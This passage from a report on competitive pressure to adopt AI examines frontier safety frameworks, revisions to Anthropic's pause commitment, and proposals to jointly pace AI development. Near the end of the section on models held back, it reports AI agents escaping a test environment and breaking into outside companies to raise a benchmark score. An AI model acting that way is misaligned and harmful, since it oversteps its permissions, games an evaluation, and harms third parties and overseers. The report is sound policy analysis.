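| Giving it up | 177 of 644 Spanish adopters did | Expensive and rare | Easy to cancel, harder to rehire staff |
| Decision needed | A purchase | A purchase and a long project | Sometimes none |

Of the small American firms that started business in 2025, 6.5 percent paid for an AI tool in their first month, compared with 1.6 percent of those that started in 2023, according to JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*. A low price makes it easier for a firm to follow its rivals, but it also means that many firms will adopt AI without waiting for them. Competition could then force adoption only on firms that strongly object to it.

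Losing customers to rivals that use AI agents does not necessarily make a firm more willing to accept the security risk of using one. Suppose an agent saves 0.2 on each of a firm's 100 orders, or 20 in total, and the owner would give up 18 to avoid the risk, so the firm adopts the agent. If rivals with agents then take a fifth of the orders, the saving falls to 16, which is no longer enough to justify the risk. Rivals' agents would force a reluctant firm to adopt only if they changed what customers expect, for example an answer within a minute at any hour. It is unclear whether that is happening.

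Getting much out of AI takes money and effort. About 20 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs had limited their use of AI, and only 37 percent said AI had contributed anything to profit, about the same as a year earlier. Reorganising work around agents may take as much effort as installing ERP did.

A firm that adopts an AI agent first may not keep its lead for long, because competitors can usually subscribe to the same one. This weakens the case for rushing, since a firm that waits can catch up sooner than one that still faced a two-year ERP project. Fast copying could also help firms jointly hold back from adopting, as it helped stock exchanges avoid batch auctions, but this is harder with agents because a company often cannot tell whether a person or an agent did a rival's work.

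A firm can try an AI agent for a month and cancel it, which should encourage adoption but also limit how long a mistaken or reluctant adoption lasts. Any layoffs that follow are much harder to undo, because experienced staff find other jobs. Firms that keep their staff while they test agents can therefore stop using them more easily.

Firms can acquire AI agents without deciding to adopt them, because software vendors are adding agents to products that companies already use. *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks* (Mills, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40 percent of business applications would include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent in 2025. Mills also cites research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which most organisations had found previously unknown agents in their systems. Employees can also introduce AI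 themselves. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, although only 18 percent of firms reported using it in a business function.

A firm's decision can change when an agent arrives already switched on. Suppose an agent is worth 2 to a firm whose owner would give up 2.5 to avoid having it. If the vendor offers it as a free option, the owner declines. If it arrives switched on, and switching it off takes staff time worth 1, refusing means giving up 3 in total, which is more than 2.5, so the owner keeps it. The firm has then adopted an agent its owner did not want, without any influence from its competitors. Competition may still matter among the vendors, if each adds agents because the others have.

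### Whether directors have a duty to adopt

Ziekenoppasser-Powell (2026) argues in *Adopt or Be Undercut* that once rivals have used AI to lower costs across an industry, directors' legal duty to run their companies efficiently will require them, at a minimum, to adopt it, and that firms that refuse will eventually disappear. If courts accepted this view of directors' duty, an owner's objection to AI would carry little weight in a listed company, because its directors answer to all the shareholders.

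This is a prediction, and the law gives directors more discretion than the prediction implies. British law requires them to do what they believe in good faith will make the company succeed, while considering employees' interests among other matters. American courts generally do not second-guess an informed decision made in good faith. A board that studied agents and decided to wait would be hard to sue successfully, especially while matched comparisons show no clear loss of sales from waiting. A board that let agents make important decisions without adequate controls might find that harder to defend.

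## AI developers and voluntary restraint

Companies that use AI agents seldom publish what they would refuse to do with them. The developers of the strongest AI models do, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, so their conduct can be compared with a preference they stated beforehand. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and gave competition as one reason. OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its requirements if a competitor is careless. Both companies now call for limits that would bind every leading developer, but no such limits are in force. Governments and the companies themselves have held back particular models, usually for weeks or months.

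### What the frameworks promise

A framework names abilities that could make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It also describes the safeguards the company should have in place when a model crosses a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve developers with such frameworks in late 2025, none of them Chinese.

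| | What the company promises | What it says about competitors that do less |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No release above a "High" threshold without sufficient safeguards, and a halt to development above a "Critical" one until it has specified safeguards | It may adjust its requirements, under certain conditions |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Public risk reports and safety goals, with delays only in certain situations | It cannot commit to its own industry-wide recommendations alone |
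| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | No broad release until an internal body approves a written safety case | Its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

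OpenAI's exception for competitors applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and assess whether the adjustment meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this exception.

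The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a competitor releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 but not to 2, so the exception alone could not drive safeguards to zero. But the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone else. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because a company can argue that one more risky model adds little to the danger from the first, and the next company can argue the same.

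According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update to the *Frontier Safety Framework* required Google to act on some risks before a model reaches a critical level, and raised its security standard against misuse. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports an approval rule and a remark about industry-wide security. Google was more explicit in the February 2025 version, where it wrote that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

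### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whether or not its competitors did.

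The table lists every revision in 2025 and 2026, based on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Split the threshold for AI that does AI research into two levels, and dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at the safety level then coming into use |
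| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Replaced the commitment to pause with company plans, public reports and promises that depend on competitors |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarified the AI research threshold, and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Let the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic request outside reviews of risk reports |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
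| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Specified that AI research has not crossed the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making it much faster than it would otherwise be |

The two 2025 revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) kept the commitment to pause but changed the conditions around it. Version 3.0 removed the commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, call version 3.0 the most significant update the policy has had. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

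Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

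Anthropic's decision is the clearest case in the industries examined here of a company giving up a stated safety commitment because of its rivals. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was responding to a forecast, like the brokers that the SEC expected to drop their risk checks.

The old commitment was also becoming harder to keep. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed the AI research threshold, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that the model's risks were under control. Even if competition was the main reason, Anthropic may also have dropped the commitment because it would soon have applied, or because nobody could measure the threshold reliably.

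### When Anthropic would still delay

The current policy contains two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

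Neither promise would apply if even one careless competitor had a similar model, because Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead and could no longer show that all its competitors were careful. The old commitment would have covered that situation, which is also when a pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

The promises still matter as statements of preference. A company that promises to hold back if all its competitors do is describing an assurance game, in which it would race only because others were racing. None of the robot buyers, trading firms or ERP customers made a similar promise in writing. The AI developers' promises remain untested because their conditions have not clearly been met.

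*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold itself, based on what it expected from future models, and that it was still evaluating the implications. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if AI is likely to be the reason that progress doubles, so that two years of ordinary progress happen in one. For example, if models normally become 9 times larger in a year, after allowing for better algorithms, they would have to become 81 times larger in a year.

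In August, Anthropic had publicly estimated a speed-up of less than two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. With so small a margin, the definition of the threshold matters a great deal, and Anthropic, which is itself subject to the threshold, had revised that definition in April and again in July.

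Meeting the threshold leads to more logging of AI development, more security research and outside reviews. It does not by itself require a delay. To justify going ahead by arguing that competitors pose similar risks, Anthropic must compare its safeguards with theirs in a risk report, and its board and oversight trust must both approve.

### Models held back, limited or withdrawn

Developers have sometimes held back a model even without a framework that required it.

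| Model | What happened | Who decided | What others did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI), 2019 | OpenAI withheld the full version for nine months | The company | Two graduate students published a copy after six months |
| Claude (Anthropic), 2022 | Anthropic had a working model in spring 2022 and released it in March 2023 | The company | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI), 2025 | OpenAI postponed it in July for more safety tests and released it in August | The company | Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released a strong open-weight model the same week |
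| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws | The company | OpenAI offered a cybersecurity model to vetted users a week later |
| Anthropic's two most advanced models, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew them on 12 June and restored them on 1 July | The US Commerce Department, using export controls | OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |

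(Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run.)

The release of the first Claude comes closest to forced adoption. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began releasing it once the gap with publicly available models was smaller. It therefore held back until a competitor had such a product. Its stated reason for waiting was to avoid speeding up the field, and a release after ChatGPT would speed it up much less, so the timing need not reflect fear of losing the market to ChatGPT. In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic's preference cost had fallen because a rival had adopted. It is doubtful that Anthropic ended up worse off than if nobody had released a chatbot, since it became one of the most successful companies in the industry.

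OpenAI delayed both GPT-2 and its open-weight model, and other developers did not wait. It released GPT-2 in full after seeing little misuse, and the open-weight model after finishing its tests. Neither delay seems to have hurt the company much. In the case of Mythos Preview, the main competitor also restricted its model, although companies can have commercial reasons for a restricted launch, such as a shortage of computing power.

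OpenAI also paused model training in 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. It disclosed the incident on 21 July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause shows that a leading developer can stop on its own for a while when it has an immediate reason, but not that one would stop for a risk that is still hypothetical.

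The government's intervention in June was different because Anthropic had no choice. A June executive order had called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government early access to top models and ruled out any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the export controls and the request to OpenAI amount to licensing in practice. A power used this way can stop a particular model quickly, but it gives a developer little assurance about its competitors if nobody knows when the government will use it. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangements, according to The Information.

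### The calls for joint limits

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. It was responding to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic's condition for pausing was that several well-resourced developers in several countries stop under the same terms (Fortune, 2026). It argued that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued.

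OpenAI took a different position that week, writing that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. The letter asked for the means to slow development, not for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,200 people signed it, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that senior executives were among them. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

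Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with an essay proposing three steps: evaluators inside each company with employee-like access, joint control of the pace of AI development by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China while keeping export controls. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and has begun working with such evaluators.

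That month, six companies signed a much milder agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

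Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Even a strict agreement would therefore have left Google, a leading competitor, unrestrained.

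*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the benefits are large.

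On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for completing tasks and may gain abilities without predicting text any better.

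The companies' disagreement over which measure to use is encouraging in one respect, because both were discussing how a limit would work. But each also has reason to prefer a measure that constrains the other more.

### Why a developer would ask to be bound

Suppose four equally matched developers are racing. Each adds one point to the danger by racing, and each would pay 2 to remove a point. A developer that slows down alone loses 5 in business. If all four slow down, each loses only 1, because customers have no faster developer to switch to. A developer that races while the other three are slow gains 4 in extra business. The table shows one developer's gain or loss compared with all four racing.

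| | The other three race | The other three slow down |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 0 | +10 |
| It slows down | −3 | +7 |

Every developer would rather all slow down than all race, yet each does better by racing whatever the others do. A developer can therefore refuse to slow down alone and still ask for a law that slows everyone, without hypocrisy. The brokers who welcomed the market access rule were in a similar position.

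This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise among the four would not hold. If racing alone brought in less than 1 in extra business, it would become an assurance game, and a credible promise could be enough. Anthropic's conditional commitments imply that it sees itself in an assurance game, but its stock market filing suggests the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can speed up its own development, and that it will not limit its pace unilaterally beyond accepting evaluators.

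Verification matters in both games. Stock exchanges could see one another's trading rules, and the dockworkers' union can see a new crane. But an AI developer can train a model and use it internally for months without competitors knowing, so a developer willing to match its competitors' restraint cannot tell whether they are holding back. That may be why the employees' letter asked for tools before limits, and why both of Amodei's plans include evaluators inside the companies.

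### Whether limits would serve incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, argues that a pause is convenient for a company whose revenue would continue during it. A newcomer with no customers would have to stop before earning anything.

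The charge applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. Audits and risk assessments cost about the same for a company of any size, so they burden small ones most. A limit on how quickly the strongest models improve would restrict the leaders first and let others catch up. Anthropic has also written that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A pause would also cost Anthropic money, since by Mowshowitz's count it has committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, presumably because it expects fast growth.

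The companies' conduct on bills is better evidence than their essays. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill under discussion. It would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and would change (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Someone who believed the November essay would have expected a stronger bill, although a company may propose what it thinks can pass.

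### Whether competition is an excuse

Some critics think that the developers simply want to go fast. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he did not see the June proposal as a genuine call to slow down. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was essentially giving up hard commitments and would rely on arguments that it itself found reasonable.

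Any AI developer that races can say its rivals made it necessary, and the claim is hard to disprove. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), while it plans to build that technology faster. Companies' warnings to investors, including this one, are weak evidence of what their managers think.

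The best reply is that the companies have sometimes made sacrifices without waiting for competitors to do the same. Anthropic held back the release of Claude in 2022 and gave outside evaluators access before any law required it, and Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. These sacrifices were real but small compared with a long pause. They show that the companies have some preference for restraint, but not how much they would give up for it, and the withdrawal of the old commitment suggests a limit.

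### When safety sells

The third objection is that a safety preference may not be a sacrifice. Companies prefer suppliers they trust, and researchers may prefer employers with good reputations. Amodei relies on such preferences for what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

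If he is right, competition spreads some safety measures instead of eroding them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks after Anthropic did, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But a measure that attracts customers or staff needs no restraint, since a company that cared only about profit would adopt it too. A company shows restraint when it keeps a measure that loses money. Publishing a framework costs little, and the practice spread. A promise to stop regardless of competitors could cost a great deal, and Anthropic, the company best known for making one, withdrew it. SB 53 may encourage vaguer promises, because a developer writes its own framework and is then legally bound by it.
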